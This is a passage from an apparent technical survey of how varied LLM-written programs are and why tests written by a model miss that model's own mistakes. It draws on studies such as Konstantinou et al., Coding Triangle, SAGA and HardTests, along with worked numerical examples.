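Sampling at temperature $T$ changes the probability of each possible next token from $p$ to a value proportional to $p^{1/T}$. Suppose one token decides between the formula and the loop, with probabilities of 90% and 10% at a temperature of 1. The loop's probability falls to about 1% at a temperature of 0.5 and rises to 25% at a temperature of 2.

Raising the temperature makes rare methods more likely, but it never changes which method is most likely. If the loop starts at 0.1%, a temperature of 1.2 raises it to only about 0.3%. The higher temperature also applies to every other token in the program, including those where anything but the likely choice is a mistake.

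In Jangra and Muresan's experiment with three open models, raising the temperature from 0.2 to 0.8 increased the Vendi score, a measure of diversity, by about 1, and raising it to 1.2 added about another 0.5. The weaker models also produced fewer correct programs as the temperature rose. Asking for a new solution each time increased the score by 0.98 to 6.22, depending on the model, although part of that gain came from having more programs.

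Model size may also affect how much programs vary. *Towards a Measure of Algorithm Similarity* (2025) reports that larger models wrote more varied sorting programs, judged by their use of memory and computation. This result comes from one problem, sorting, which has an unusually large number of well-known algorithms.

### What instruction tuning and reinforcement learning change

A newly trained language model only continues text. Developers then train it on example answers to instructions, and often then use reinforcement learning, which makes high-reward answers more likely. *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content* (Shypula, Li and colleagues, 2025) found that whether this later training reduces variety, as many people expect, depends on whether invalid programs are counted.

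Researchers gave Llama models at different stages of training 108 open-ended tasks. Each task described an input and let the model decide what to compute from it. A program was valid if it ran without errors and returned something on every test input, and two programs counted as the same if they gave identical outputs. The score was the number of different valid programs divided by the number of attempts.

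A tuned model's valid programs can be less varied than the original model's, yet its overall score can be higher because it produces more valid programs. Suppose that, in 100 attempts each, the original model produces 20 valid programs, all different, and the tuned model produces 80 valid programs of 40 different kinds. Variety among valid programs falls from 100% to 50%, but the number of different valid programs doubles, so the score rises from 0.20 to 0.40. Shypula and colleagues found this pattern in models trained on preferences between answers, including by reinforcement learning.

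These results apply only indirectly to contest problems, because all correct solutions to a problem give the same outputs and this measure would count them as one program. The more relevant finding is that tuned models, especially those trained with reinforcement learning, wrote code with less varied wording and structure.

Reinforcement learning need not reduce the variety of correct programs. Developers usually add a penalty for moving too far from the original model, and Shypula and colleagues note that in theory this should preserve some of the original model's variety. If every correct program earns the same reward, ideal training would multiply all their probabilities by the same factor. Suppose a model uses the formula correctly 60% of the time, uses the loop correctly 5% of the time and is otherwise wrong. If training removed all the wrong programs, the shares would rise to about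 92% and 8%, and the ratio between them would remain twelve to one.

In practice, training uses small batches of samples. Eight samples from that model would contain no correct loop about 66% of the time, and the update would then reinforce only the formula. Over many batches, this can make a rare method disappear by chance. Jangra and Muresan cite a 2026 study that used a plagiarism detector on model code and examined how rewarding correctness alone leads a model to repeat the same implementations.

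### Recognising the author

Stable habits should let a classifier recognise a model's programs. Researchers have tried to do this with handmade style features, neural networks and measures of how predictable the code is, but Xu and colleagues note that many studies have pointed out limitations in existing detectors. They studied how models influence code instead of trying to detect model-written code.

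A classifier's high accuracy on familiar models is weak evidence of its accuracy on new ones, because coding style differs between models. In Wang, Jiang and colleagues' sample, CodeLlama and StarCoder2 sometimes left notes about unfinished work or lines of disabled code, while GPT-4 did neither and wrote more explanatory comments. A classifier that relied on disabled code would therefore miss GPT-4's programs. A more useful test is to train the classifier on programs from some models and measure its accuracy on an unseen model from a different developer. The choice of human programs matters just as much, because a classifier trained on old contest code with short identifiers may mislabel human code with longer ones as model-written.

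### The human baseline is moving

Xu and colleagues found that the names people use in code are getting longer. They collected 22,074 code repositories linked to research papers from 2020 to 2025. In the Python code, the share of function names in snake case rose from 40.7% in the first quarter of 2023 to 49.8% in the third quarter of 2025. Fewer names were single letters or ended in digits.

All these changes bring code closer to what models write, but they don't prove that models caused them. Some began before language models became common, and Python's official style guide recommends snake case, so better programmer training or automatic checkers could have the same effect. The trend also doesn't show whether people changed their habits or pasted in a model's code.

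An experiment gives better evidence of cause. In *Like Taking the Path of Least Resistance*, Saghi, Huang and Chattopadhyay (2026) asked 20 university students to complete two programming tasks with GitHub Copilot, running GPT-4.1, and two without it. In each condition, one task required an efficient algorithm and the other required designing a small application. Half of the students started with Copilot, and nobody could use the web.

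With Copilot, 32 of 40 solutions were correct, compared with 18 of 40 without it. The researchers compared the solutions that were at least partly correct, using a model that turns each one into a list of numbers so that similar solutions are close together. On the algorithmic tasks, the average distance between solutions was 44.9% smaller with Copilot. On the design tasks, the distance did not change significantly.

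The result for algorithms is plausible but rests on little data. Only two of the four algorithmic questions had enough solutions in both conditions to compare directly. Distances between solutions fell from 0.361 without Copilot to 0.231 with it on one question, and from 0.223 to 0.112 on the other. People without Copilot also submitted more unfinished code and plain-language descriptions, and this mix of forms may have increased the distances. When the researchers counted the main ideas in the algorithmic tasks by hand, they found nine without Copilot and six with it, which was not a significant difference. People with Copilot may therefore have had nearly as many ideas but chosen the same few more often.

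If models narrow people's choices, the gap in variety between human and model programs could shrink over the years because people's programs have become less varied, even if models have not changed. This is another reason to keep comparing models' programs with the same set of older human solutions.

### Which differences matter

A difference is harmless if replacing one program with the other would change nothing that anyone relies on. Longer names and extra blank lines are usually harmless. They may make the program easier or harder to read, but it gives the same answers in the same time.

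Calling a different function can matter more, even though Wang, Jiang and colleagues count it as style. Suppose a project has its own function for checking file names, and a model's program uses Python's built-in check instead. The model's program passes the same tests as programs that call the project's function. If the developers later change the rule in that function, the programs that call it will follow the new rule, but the model's program will keep following the old one.

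Missing a whole method can have larger consequences. In one *DivAlgo* problem, one human solution simulates a process step by step, while another calculates the results of larger and larger jumps in advance. The two need different amounts of time and memory. If a model only wrote simulations, all its programs could pass on small inputs and run out of time on large ones, so a second sample from the same model would not help as a backup.

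Using a single method is sometimes fine. In the counting problem, a model that sometimes used a loop instead of the formula would only write slower programs. Variety matters more when someone needs an independent check, wants to learn several approaches, or doesn't yet know which method will suit the real inputs. Even then, variety offers limited protection, since Nogueira and colleagues found that programs with quite different structures often failed the same tests.

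A few samples are also not enough to establish that a method is missing. If none of 50 programs uses it, its true share could still be as high as about 6%. Asking the model for the method by name is a more direct check. If the model then writes a correct program with it, the method was only rare. If the model still fails after many attempts, users who need the method will have to get it elsewhere.

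## Why a model's tests miss the same model's mistakes

A wrong program can pass tests written by the same model for three reasons:

- *Shared misreading*: the model misunderstands the problem in the same way when it writes the program and when it writes the tests.
- *Steering*: the program is already in the model's context, the text it works from, and the model writes expected outputs that match what the program does instead of what the problem asks for.
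- *Weak inputs*: the inputs are too easy to make the program go wrong.

Each cause has a different remedy. Asking for tests in a new session keeps the model's earlier solution from steering them, but the model may still misread the problem. Computing the expected outputs with a reference solution removes both causes of error, but the test inputs may still be too weak to expose a mistake.

In *"No Free Lunch" when using Large Language Models to Verify Self-Generated Programs* (2024), a single model wrote programs and tests from the same descriptions, and the tests were often irrelevant. Later experiments help separate the causes.

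### What a test needs to catch a fault

A test catches a fault only if two things are true. Its input must *trigger* the fault, meaning that the faulty program and the reference solution give different outputs. Its expected output must also be right. The counting problem, where the answer is $b - a + 1$, shows what happens otherwise:

| Faulty program | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Stores numbers in 32 bits | 3 and 7, expect 5 | Passes, because the input doesn't trigger the fault |
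| Prints $b - a$ | 3 and 7, expect 4 | Passes, because the test contains the same mistake |
| Prints $b - a$ | 3 and 7, expect 6 | Fails, but a correct program would fail too |
| Prints $b - a$ | 3 and 7, expect 5 | Fails, and a correct program would pass |

Only the last test catches the fault. If $f(x)$ is the faulty program's output on input $x$, $r(x)$ is the reference solution's output and $y$ is the expected output, then the chance that one test catches the fault is

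$$P(\text{catch}) = P\big(f(x) \neq r(x)\big) \times P\big(y = r(x) \mid f(x) \neq r(x)\big).$$

Weak inputs lower the first factor. Shared misreading and steering lower the second.

### Hiding the program from the test writer

Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026), in *On the risk of coding before testing*, measured steering directly on Claude Haiku 4.5, Llama 3.3 70B, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-5-mini. The tasks came from MBPP, HumanEval+ (HumanEval with many more tests) and BigCodeBench (1,140 harder tasks that use 139 Python libraries).

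To collect faulty programs, the researchers asked each model for ten programs per task at a temperature of 0.8 and ran them on the benchmark's tests. They kept programs that gave at least one wrong output, but discarded those that crashed and those that failed more than half of the tests, because faults that fail so many tests are easy to find. If a task still had several faulty programs, they kept the one that failed the fewest tests, so the faults in the study are deliberately hard to detect.

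The models then wrote tests for these programs. If a test didn't compile, the model could repair it, but it got no other feedback. The researchers counted a fault as detected if a test failed on the faulty program and passed on the reference solution, so a test that failed only because its expected output was wrong did not count.

One study compared two ways of asking a model for tests. In the first, the faulty program was already in the conversation as the model's reply to an earlier request for code. In the second, the model started a new session and saw only the task. Tests from the shared session detected about 14% of the faults, while tests from the new session detected 25%. All five models did better in the new session, with statistically significant gains of 7.9 to 17.7 percentage points. The faulty programs were the same both times, so the lower detection rate comes from having the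 program and the earlier exchange in the context.

Adding the program to a fresh request had a similar effect. Tests written from both the task description and the program had a fault detection rate 13.2 points lower, on average, than tests written from the description alone. Removing the description and leaving only the program lowered detection by another 1.9 points, a change that was not significant for any model.

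Tests written from a vague task description alone detected more faults than tests written from the full description and the program. Konstantinou and colleagues found this on MBPP, using three sets of deliberately weakened descriptions from an earlier study. The difference was 10.6 to 14.0 percentage points.

### Where the loss comes from

The researchers tried three common ways of improving a model's answers: having it summarise the program before testing it, reason step by step about what to test, or check its first set of tests by answering questions about them. When the model could see the faulty program, the tests from all three methods detected about 13 to 16 points fewer faults than tests from a plain request that showed only the task. GPT-5-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, which ran with built-in reasoning, lost about as much as the other models.

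Neither the number of tests nor their coverage, the share of a program's lines that they run, explains the difference. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote 7,789 tests when checking its own program and 4,374 when given only the task, yet the smaller set found more faults. For every model, giving it the program as well as the task changed average coverage by less than half a percentage point.

Tests written from the task alone detected the most faults, even though they often had the lowest triggering rate. Seeing the program apparently did not make the inputs worse, and may have helped the models choose inputs that reached the fault. But when they saw the program, the models then wrote the wrong expected output. Konstantinou and colleagues draw this conclusion cautiously because they did not check the expected outputs directly. Their definitions support it, though, since a set of tests that triggers a fault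 without detecting it must have a wrong expected output for the inputs that trigger the fault.

*Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate* (2026) reports that higher coverage correlated at least moderately with better bug detection when models wrote tests from correct code, but only weakly when they wrote tests from buggy code. This limits coverage as a measure of test quality, since a test can run the faulty line and still expect the faulty result.

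Ficek, Majumdar and colleagues (2025), in *Scoring Verifiers*, built sets of up to five solutions per problem, ranging from fully correct to almost entirely wrong. They asked models to write ten tests per problem and checked how well the tests ranked the solutions. Every model they compared did worse when it could see a possibly incorrect solution, even though the prompt warned that the solution "may or may not be correct".

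### The faults that independent tests still missed

Hiding the program from the model is worthwhile, but it does not make the model's tests reliable on subtle faults. Tests from a new session still missed about three-quarters of the faults.

Much of what remains is probably due to weak test inputs. The filter removed programs that failed more than half of the benchmark's tests, so it would have removed $b - a$, which fails on every input. It would have kept a program that fails only on very large numbers, if few of the tests used them. Programs that badly misread the problem are therefore rare in this collection, and a small set of tests is likely to miss a fault that appears on few inputs.

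A model can still misread a small part of a task, such as what to do with an empty list, and a new session may not correct it. Some of the "faults" may be reasonable readings of vague MBPP tasks, in which case a test based on the same reading counts as a miss. The 25% covers only hard faults under a strict definition, so it is not the share of all mistakes that a model's tests catch.

*How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion with a different set of programs, written by five models, with code generated ten times for each task. Deriving the expected outputs from the description in ordinary language improved fault detection, but not enough to make the tests reliable. The paper recommends that a person check the expected outputs.

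### Exchanging model material for human material

In *Coding Triangle*, Zhang and colleagues gave models material written either by the models themselves or by humans, and measured the difference. In the experiments on tests, the models supplied only the inputs.

| What the model received | What it wrote | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Its own analysis | Code | Little change, and sometimes worse if the analysis was flawed |
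| A human analysis | Code | Much better overall, though many hard problems remained unsolved |
| A human analysis | Test inputs | No significant improvement |
| A correct human solution | Test inputs | Clearly better, especially on the hardest problems |

The results for code fit the idea of shared misreading. A model's own analysis contains only what the model could already have worked out from the problem, and if the analysis misreads a condition, the code is likely to repeat the mistake. An accurate analysis from a person or another model can correct the misreading. Qwen2.5-Coder-32B did about as well with analyses from stronger reasoning models as with human ones.

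Models also write wrong programs for reasons other than misreading the problem. On easy problems, human analyses helped DeepSeek-V3 and QwQ-32B only a little, and Zhang and colleagues attribute the remaining errors to reasoning and implementation. This suggests that a model can follow a correct method and still get a detail wrong.

Showing a model a human solution helped in Zhang and colleagues' experiment, while Konstantinou and colleagues found losses when models could see a program. The human solutions were correct, and Zhang and colleagues took the expected outputs from the official solution, so the models could not copy a mistake into those outputs. The two experiments are compatible if seeing code helps a model choose inputs but also influences the outputs it expects. They suggest letting the model see the program when it chooses inputs, then getting the expected outputs from a source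 that has not seen it.

### Passing one's own tests

Zhang and colleagues also ran models' programs on tests from the same models. When a model wrote both the inputs and the expected outputs, its pass rate was up to 40 percentage points higher than on the official tests. When the model generated random inputs and a correct solution computed the expected outputs, the difference was at most 5 points. Models sometimes passed their own tests on the hardest problems even when their programs failed the official tests on every one of those problems.

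The 5-point figure isolates the effect of weak inputs fairly well. All the expected outputs are correct, so a wrong program can pass only if none of the inputs triggers its fault. The 40-point figure combines the effects of weak inputs and shared misreading, as well as steering if the model could see its program when it wrote the tests.

The difference between the two figures doesn't isolate the effect of wrong expected outputs, for three reasons. Both figures are maximums, which may come from different models or levels of difficulty. The inputs probably differ too, because a model that has to work out each answer itself tends to choose small inputs, while a random generator can produce large ones. Wrong expected outputs can also lower the pass rate as well as raise it, since they make correct programs fail.

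A better comparison would keep the model's test inputs and replace only its expected outputs with those of a reference solution. If a wrong program passed the original tests but fails the new ones, it passed because an expected output was wrong. If it still passes, the inputs were too weak to expose its mistake.

### Judging one's own work

A model can also judge a program by reading it instead of running tests. Zhang and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 whether solutions were correct. Its accuracy on human solutions fell as the problems got harder. On its own solutions, it fell at first, then rose again on the hardest problems. The researchers interpret this as a sign that the model can recognise its own mistakes.

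The rise is weaker evidence than it seems. Most of the model's solutions to the hardest problems are wrong, so a judge can be accurate just by rejecting nearly everything. If only 5% of the solutions are right, a judge that rejects them all is 95% accurate.

DeepSeek-V3 also tended to accept its own solutions more often than QwQ-32B's. This may be because a model overlooks mistakes that come from its own misunderstanding, but it could also be because more of DeepSeek-V3's solutions were right. Comparing how often DeepSeek-V3 accepts wrong solutions from each model would be more informative.

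Models showed a similar weakness when they judged tests. QwQ-32B recognised up to 90% of the official tests as correct, but when the models judged their own tests, most of their mistakes were accepting wrong ones. Having the same model recheck its tests can therefore remove some bad ones, but this is least reliable when the model still accepts the reasoning behind them.

### Repairing programs with self-written tests

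In self-debugging, a model runs its program on its own tests and rewrites the program if any test fails, so a wrong test can lead it to break a correct program. Chen, Tao and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Revisit Self-Debugging with Self-Generated Tests for Code Generation*, using GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama-3-70B and Qwen2.5-Coder-7B. Each model wrote ten tests per problem from the description.

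On HumanEval, 97.6% of GPT-4o's test inputs were valid and 89.8% of its expected outputs were right. All ten expected outputs were right on 59.2% of problems, compared with the roughly 34% expected if errors were independent. The wrong outputs therefore cluster on particular problems, as they would if the model misread a problem and got several of its tests wrong as a result.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score on HumanEval+ fell from 89.0% to 79.3% after two rounds of self-debugging with details of the failed tests, which the model had written itself. The same procedure with the benchmark's tests raised the score to 94.5%. The model could use accurate feedback, so the main obstacle was the quality of its tests.

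Chen, Tao and colleagues also compared the verdicts of the models' tests with the true ones. For GPT-4o, their counts give these percentages:

| | HumanEval | MBPP | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong programs that failed the model's tests | 80% | 67% | 96% |
| Correct programs that failed the model's tests | 38% | 32% | 70% |
| Failing programs that were actually wrong | 23% | 38% | 62% |

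LiveCodeBench is a collection of contest problems and is much harder than the other two. Self-written tests failed nearly all the wrong programs there, as the top row shows, but they also failed 70% of the correct ones. Many of those failures came from wrong expected outputs, which would not count as detection under Konstantinou and colleagues' stricter definition. Even so, wrong programs failed more often than correct ones on all three benchmarks, so the tests carried some information.

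The bottom row helps explain why self-debugging worked better on harder problems. On HumanEval, more than three-quarters of the programs that GPT-4o had to reconsider were already correct. Most were wrong on LiveCodeBench, so rewriting them put fewer correct programs at risk. GPT-4o's LiveCodeBench score rose from 46.0% to 49.1% after two rounds of feedback that reported only that its program had failed. None of the other three models improved overall with feedback from its own tests.

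The researchers then left out the expected outputs. The models saw the values of the program's variables as it ran on their test inputs and had to decide whether anything was wrong. After two rounds, all four models scored 0.5 to 1.6 points higher on LiveCodeBench than they had at first. Results on the easier benchmarks were mixed, but the large losses disappeared. Running a program can therefore help a model find mistakes even when the outputs the model expects are too unreliable to use.

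### Writing the tests before the code

In test-driven development, programmers write the tests first, so that the tests record what the program should do rather than what it happens to do. When a language model writes the tests first, its program cannot influence them because it does not exist yet.

Hiding an existing program from the model protects its tests as much as writing the tests first, because what the model can see matters more than the order. Konstantinou and colleagues call their new-session condition "test-driven", but the faulty programs already existed and the model had no access to them.

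If a model writes its tests first, they can also influence the program. Suppose a model writes the test "3 and 7, expect 4" and then writes a program to pass it. The wrong test may lead the model to print $b - a$, even if it would otherwise have solved the problem correctly. Konstantinou and colleagues did not measure this effect because they kept the programs fixed. To avoid influence in either direction, one session can write the tests and another the program, each from the task alone.

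Someone also has to decide what to do when the program fails a test. *Test-Driven Approaches to Software Engineering with Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of 87 research and supporting records, concludes that the evidence for a method depends on when the tests were written, where their expected outputs came from, who could edit them and what parts of the final evaluation were available to the method. Writing a test first offers little protection if the model may rewrite it when it fails, but if the model may not, a wrong test can force it to break a correct program. The survey adds that giving a model tests doesn't ensure it will follow them.

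### What coding agents gain from their own tests

In *Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents*, Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026) analysed 5,000 coding-agent runs on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 problems that users or developers had reported in real Python projects. Hidden tests decide whether an agent's change to the code, called a patch, solves the problem.

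Agents that wrote tests more often did not necessarily solve more problems. GPT-5.2 created test files on only 2.4% of tasks and solved 71.8%, while Kimi K2 Thinking created them on 97.6% and solved 63.4%. These models differ in many other ways, so the researchers also changed the instructions and ran the same models again:

| Model | New instruction | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|---|
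| GPT-5.2 | Write new tests | 359 | 359 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Write new tests | 371 | 366 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | Don't write new tests | 317 | 304 |
| DeepSeek v3.2 Reasoner | Don't write new tests | 300 | 291 |

None of the changes was statistically significant. Kimi K2 Thinking used 49% less input text without new tests, so its tests required a lot of extra input for whatever benefit they brought. But the results don't show that the tests were useless. The uncertainty range for Kimi K2 Thinking runs from a loss of 6.4 percentage points to a gain of 1.2, and agents in every condition could still run the project's existing tests.

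The contents of the test files may help explain the small effect. All five models that wrote enough tests to compare used more statements that printed a value than statements that checked one. Claude Opus 4.5 averaged about 20 prints and five checks per solved task. A print statement doesn't specify an expected output, so the agent has to decide whether the value looks right, usually with its own patch still in the context. Steering could also affect that decision, though the study did not test this.

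In *ExecCritic*, Tao, Peng and colleagues (2026) used separate agents to write the test and the patch. The first agent writes a test from the problem report and the original code, without seeing any attempted fix. The test must fail on the original code, although this doesn't guarantee that the test is right or that it checks the reported problem. The second agent then writes a patch and revises it up to five times if it fails the test, but can't change the test.

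The results on SWE-bench Verified depended heavily on which model wrote the tests:

| Source of the test | Patches by Qwen-3.5-35B | Patches by GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|
| No test | 61.2% | 81.5% |
| Qwen-3.5-35B | 57.3% | not reported |
| GPT-5.6 | 65.3% | 85.7% |
| Official tests | 69.4% | 89.7% |

Hiding a model's patches from the test writer is not enough if the tests are usually wrong. Qwen's tests made Qwen's patches worse even though the test writer never saw the patches. Only 22.2% of Qwen's attempts produced a test that failed on the original code and passed on the official repair, compared with 87.8% for GPT-5.6. After extra training in test writing, Qwen's rate rose to 62.2%, and its tests then raised the original repair agent's score to 64.1%.

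GPT-5.6's results are the best evidence here that a model's tests can catch its own mistakes. Its tests raised its own score by 4.2 points and Qwen's by 4.1, while the official tests raised both by 8.2. If most of GPT-5.6's misreadings appeared in both its tests and its patches, its tests should have helped Qwen more than GPT-5.6. They helped both about equally, although a weaker repair agent may also make less use of good feedback. Tao and colleagues did not test a single agent writing both the test and the patch with the same amount of computation, so the gain can't be credited solely to using separate agents.

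On SWE-bench Pro, a harder set of problems, GPT-5.6's own tests raised its score only from 61.6% to 62.3%, while official tests raised it to 73.4%. Tao and colleagues suggest that the model's tests covered too little of the required behaviour. A typical SWE-bench Pro problem has three official tests that the original code fails, compared with one on SWE-bench Verified. Each set of tests from the model focused on a single behaviour, so even a correct test could miss a mistake in another.

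## Using model-made tests to judge programs

Benchmarks use model-written tests to score other models' programs, and teachers can use them to mark students' work. Tests that catch nearly all of one group's mistakes can miss many of another's, so anyone who claims a set of tests is good should say whose wrong programs it catches.

### Scoring tests on different groups of programs

Let $W$ be the set of known wrong solutions to a problem, and let $x_S$ be 1 if the tests reject solution $S$ and 0 if they accept it. For that problem,

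$$\text{detection rate} = \frac{1}{|W|}\sum_{S \in W} x_S, \qquad \text{verifier accuracy} = \prod_{S \in W} x_S.$$

Researchers then average each score over problems. In the counting problem, suppose that twenty wrong programs from a model all print $b - a$. Of twenty wrong programs written by people, nine print $b - a$, nine ignore minus signs and two overflow 32-bit integers. The tests' expected outputs are all correct.

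| Tests | Model programs: detection rate, verifier accuracy | Human programs: detection rate, verifier accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 3 to 7 | 100%, 1 | 45%, 0 |
| 3 to 7 and −2 to 3 | 100%, 1 | 90%, 0 |
| Both, and 1 to 3,000,000,000 | 100%, 1 | 100%, 1 |

A researcher who tried the tests only on the model's programs would stop after one test. With two tests, the detection rate on human programs looks high, but verifier accuracy is still zero because of the 32-bit mistake.

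Detection rate gives more weight to common mistakes. Verifier accuracy counts a test suite as successful only if it rejects every known wrong program, so collecting more wrong programs can lower it but never raise it. Two verifier accuracies are comparable only if they were measured on the same wrong programs. Neither score takes correct programs into account, so tests that reject everything would get a perfect score on both.

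### What model-made tests miss

Ma and colleagues argue that tests built mainly from model output focus on the mistakes models make. Their collection, TCGBench, contains contest problems and wrong human submissions. When they plotted programs' error patterns, the models' errors formed tight clusters, while the human errors were widely scattered. Tests built from model data also missed a much larger share of wrong human programs than of wrong model programs. This agrees with Zhang and colleagues' results in *Coding Triangle*, but the two papers share their lead authors, so it is not independent confirmation.

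Model-made tests can also miss models' own mistakes. In LiveCodeBench, a model produces the test inputs, and a correct solution is run on them to get the expected outputs. Ma and colleagues took model programs that had passed these tests and submitted them to LeetCode, a programming site with its own hidden tests. LeetCode's tests revealed errors in 20% of the programs for medium problems and 40% of those for hard ones. Since the expected outputs came from a correct solution, the likely cause is weak inputs, which would miss mistakes whether a person or a model made them.

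Tests did worse when a model supplied both the inputs and the expected outputs. Their detection rate was often below 60%, and verifier accuracy was below 10%.

### Why more tests stop helping

Generating more random inputs is cheap, but the benefit soon shrinks. On Ma and colleagues' 270 most recent problems, going from 20 random inputs to 50 raised the detection rate only from 77.84% to 81.07%. They explain this with a formula for effective sample size from survey statistics. If people in the same household tend to give the same answers, interviewing five of them provides less information than interviewing five strangers. Similarly, $n$ tests that tend to catch the same programs are worth only about

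$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)r}$$

independent tests, where $r$ is the correlation between one test catching a program and another test catching it. If a single test catches a wrong program with probability $p$, the detection rate is approximately

$$1 - (1-p)^{n_{\text{eff}}}, \qquad \text{which approaches} \qquad 1 - (1-p)^{1/r}$$

as $n$ grows. For $p = 0.2$ and $r = 0.1$, the formula gives:

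| Number of tests | Worth this many independent tests | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 20% |
| 10 | 5.3 | 69% |
| 50 | 8.5 | 85% |
| 100 | 9.2 | 87% |
| No limit | 10.0 | 89% |

However many tests there are, they never do better than ten independent ones.

Ma and colleagues present this as an approximation, and the real limit can be quite different even when $p$ and $r$ are the same. Suppose that random inputs can never expose 29% of the wrong programs, and that each input has a 28% chance of exposing each of the others. For a wrong program chosen at random, $p$ is 0.2 and $r$ is 0.1, but detection never rises above 71%. If each input instead has about a 7% chance of exposing each program in one half and a 33% chance of exposing each program in the other half, $p$ and $r$ are unchanged, but detection reaches almost 99% after 50 tests and continues towards 100%.

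The limit therefore depends on how many wrong programs the inputs can never expose. If a generator for the counting problem picks $a$ and $b$ between −100 and 100, a million tests will not reveal the 32-bit mistake, though one large number would. Detection levelled off in the experiments, but a curve that is nearly flat at 100 tests may have reached its limit or still be rising very slowly.

Combining test inputs from different models can help because each model's inputs miss different errors. On the Codeforces problems, verifier accuracy averaged over test sets of up to 50 inputs was 20.1% with random inputs from DeepSeek-V3 and 16.9% with inputs from Qwen2.5-72B. Mixing the two raised it to 26.3%.

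### SAGA: learning from right and wrong human solutions

Ma and colleagues designed a method called SAGA to find the inputs that random generation misses. It gives a language model two kinds of human work:

- *Correct solutions.* From ten different correct programs for a problem, the model works out which special cases the programmers guarded against and where the boundary values lie.
- *Corrected mistakes.* The method pairs a participant's correct solution with the same person's last wrong submission before it. The model looks for inputs on which the two give different results.

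For example, a participant might have fixed the 32-bit mistake in the counting program by changing only how it stores numbers. Comparing the two versions would point the model towards large inputs. The model then writes scripts to generate such inputs and code to check that the inputs obey the problem's rules. A correct solution computes the expected outputs.

Here are the results with 50 tests per problem on the 270 recent problems:

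| Method | Detection rate | Verifier accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| EvalPlus, which alters existing inputs | 71.12% | 15.15% |
| Random inputs | 81.07% | 16.72% |
| SAGA with correct solutions only | 88.00% | 26.05% |
| SAGA with corrected mistakes only | 88.16% | 26.67% |
| Full SAGA | 90.62% | 32.58% |

SAGA's tests have nearly twice the verifier accuracy of random inputs, but on about two-thirds of the problems at least one known wrong program still passes. When Ma and colleagues replaced SAGA's detailed instructions with a general request to reason step by step, much of the gain disappeared and verifier accuracy fell to 19.11%.

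The wrong submissions used to score SAGA's tests may include some that SAGA used to build them. Ma and colleagues do not describe a separate set for scoring. They report an average of 41.41 submissions per problem both for those available to SAGA and for the scoring set, so an overlap seems likely. An overlap would inflate the results, because a test designed to expose a particular submission will usually reject that submission during scoring.

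The version that used only correct solutions should be less affected by the overlap, and it still beat random inputs by 9.3 percentage points, about three-fifths of full SAGA's 15.9-point advantage. The rest could come from information about human mistakes in the wrong submissions, from the overlap, or from both.

Another experiment has the same problem. When Ma and colleagues removed the wrong submissions for the Codeforces problems and doubled the number of correct solutions, verifier accuracy fell from 47.08% to 38.73%. They conclude that extra correct solutions can't replace wrong ones. But the version with wrong submissions would also have an advantage if the mistakes used to build the tests overlapped with those used to score them. Building the tests from some participants' mistakes and scoring them on other participants' mistakes would separate the two explanations.

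### Effects on scores and rankings

Suppose that a share $c$ of a model's programs are correct, the tests accept a share $a$ of the correct ones, and the detection rate for the wrong ones is $d$. The model's measured score is then

$$\text{score} = ca + (1-c)(1-d).$$

If the tests accept every correct program and reject 90% of wrong ones, a model that is right 60% of the time scores 64%, while one that is right 20% of the time scores 28%. Weak tests therefore inflate the scores of weaker models most, because those models write more wrong programs.

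If $a$ and $d$ are the same for every model, and the tests accept correct programs more often than wrong ones, the ranking stays correct. The ranking can be wrong if the tests catch one model's mistakes more often than another's. Suppose model A is right 50% of the time and model B 48%, and the tests pass every correct program but catch 95% of A's mistakes and only 85% of B's. A then scores 52.5% and B scores 55.8%. A model that wrote the tests could gain the same advantage if its tests missed its own mistakes. Kim and colleagues similarly found that a model acting as judge could inflate the scores of models that shared its errors.

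Ma and colleagues used SAGA to build a benchmark called CodeCompass from the same 270 problems, with about 50 tests each. They compared it with LiveCodeBench on 101 shared AtCoder problems, using 40 tests per problem. CodeCompass's detection rate was 93.44%, against 78.85% for LiveCodeBench, and its verifier accuracy was 30.39%, against 19.61%. The possible overlap between building and scoring affects these figures too.

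The change in models' scores doesn't depend on that overlap, since it comes from running new programs written by the models. Average pass@1 was 9.56% lower on CodeCompass in relative terms, so a score of 30% would become about 27%. Qwen2.5-72B and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B also swapped places in the ranking.

That swap is weak evidence that better tests correct model rankings. On the full CodeCompass benchmark, the two models scored 17.04% and 15.93% in C++, a difference of three problems out of 270. With scores that close, the order could easily change by chance if researchers generated new programs from the same models.

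### HardTests: separate results for people and models

Tests can mislead by accepting incorrect programs or by rejecting correct ones, and detection rate measures only the first kind of error. *HARDTESTGEN* (He, Choi and colleagues, 2025) therefore measures both. *Precision* is the share of accepted programs that are correct, and *recall* is the share of correct programs that the tests accept.

Their method, HardTestGen, asks GPT-4o for small inputs, for programs that generate random inputs, and for inputs that should make bad solutions fail. For the last kind, the model describes some flawed solutions, such as checking every possibility one by one, and writes code to generate inputs on which they would fail or take too long. Another model-written program removes inputs that break the problem's rules. Up to eight human-written solutions supply the expected outputs, and the method keeps the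 outputs on which at least two solutions largely agree. He and colleagues used HardTestGen to build HardTests, a collection of 26,600 problems, at an average cost of $0.23 per problem.

Random test inputs can miss slow programs. In one example, the task is to add up the distances from every point in a branching tree to its root, and a slow program follows each path separately. Random trees tend to have short paths, so the program finishes in time, but it runs out of time on a tree that is a single long chain.

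He and colleagues compared HardTests with two earlier collections, TACO and CodeContests. They took the true verdicts from official tests or the contest sites' own judges. In each cell of the table, precision comes first and recall second:

| Source of the programs | TACO | CodeContests | HardTests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 61.0%, 79.0% | 51.6%, 86.0% | 79.2%, 91.7% |
| GPT-4o | 87.8%, 75.4% | 84.7%, 89.0% | 93.2%, 96.5% |
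| People | 81.5%, 80.8% | 77.9%, 86.3% | 79.1%, 93.0% |

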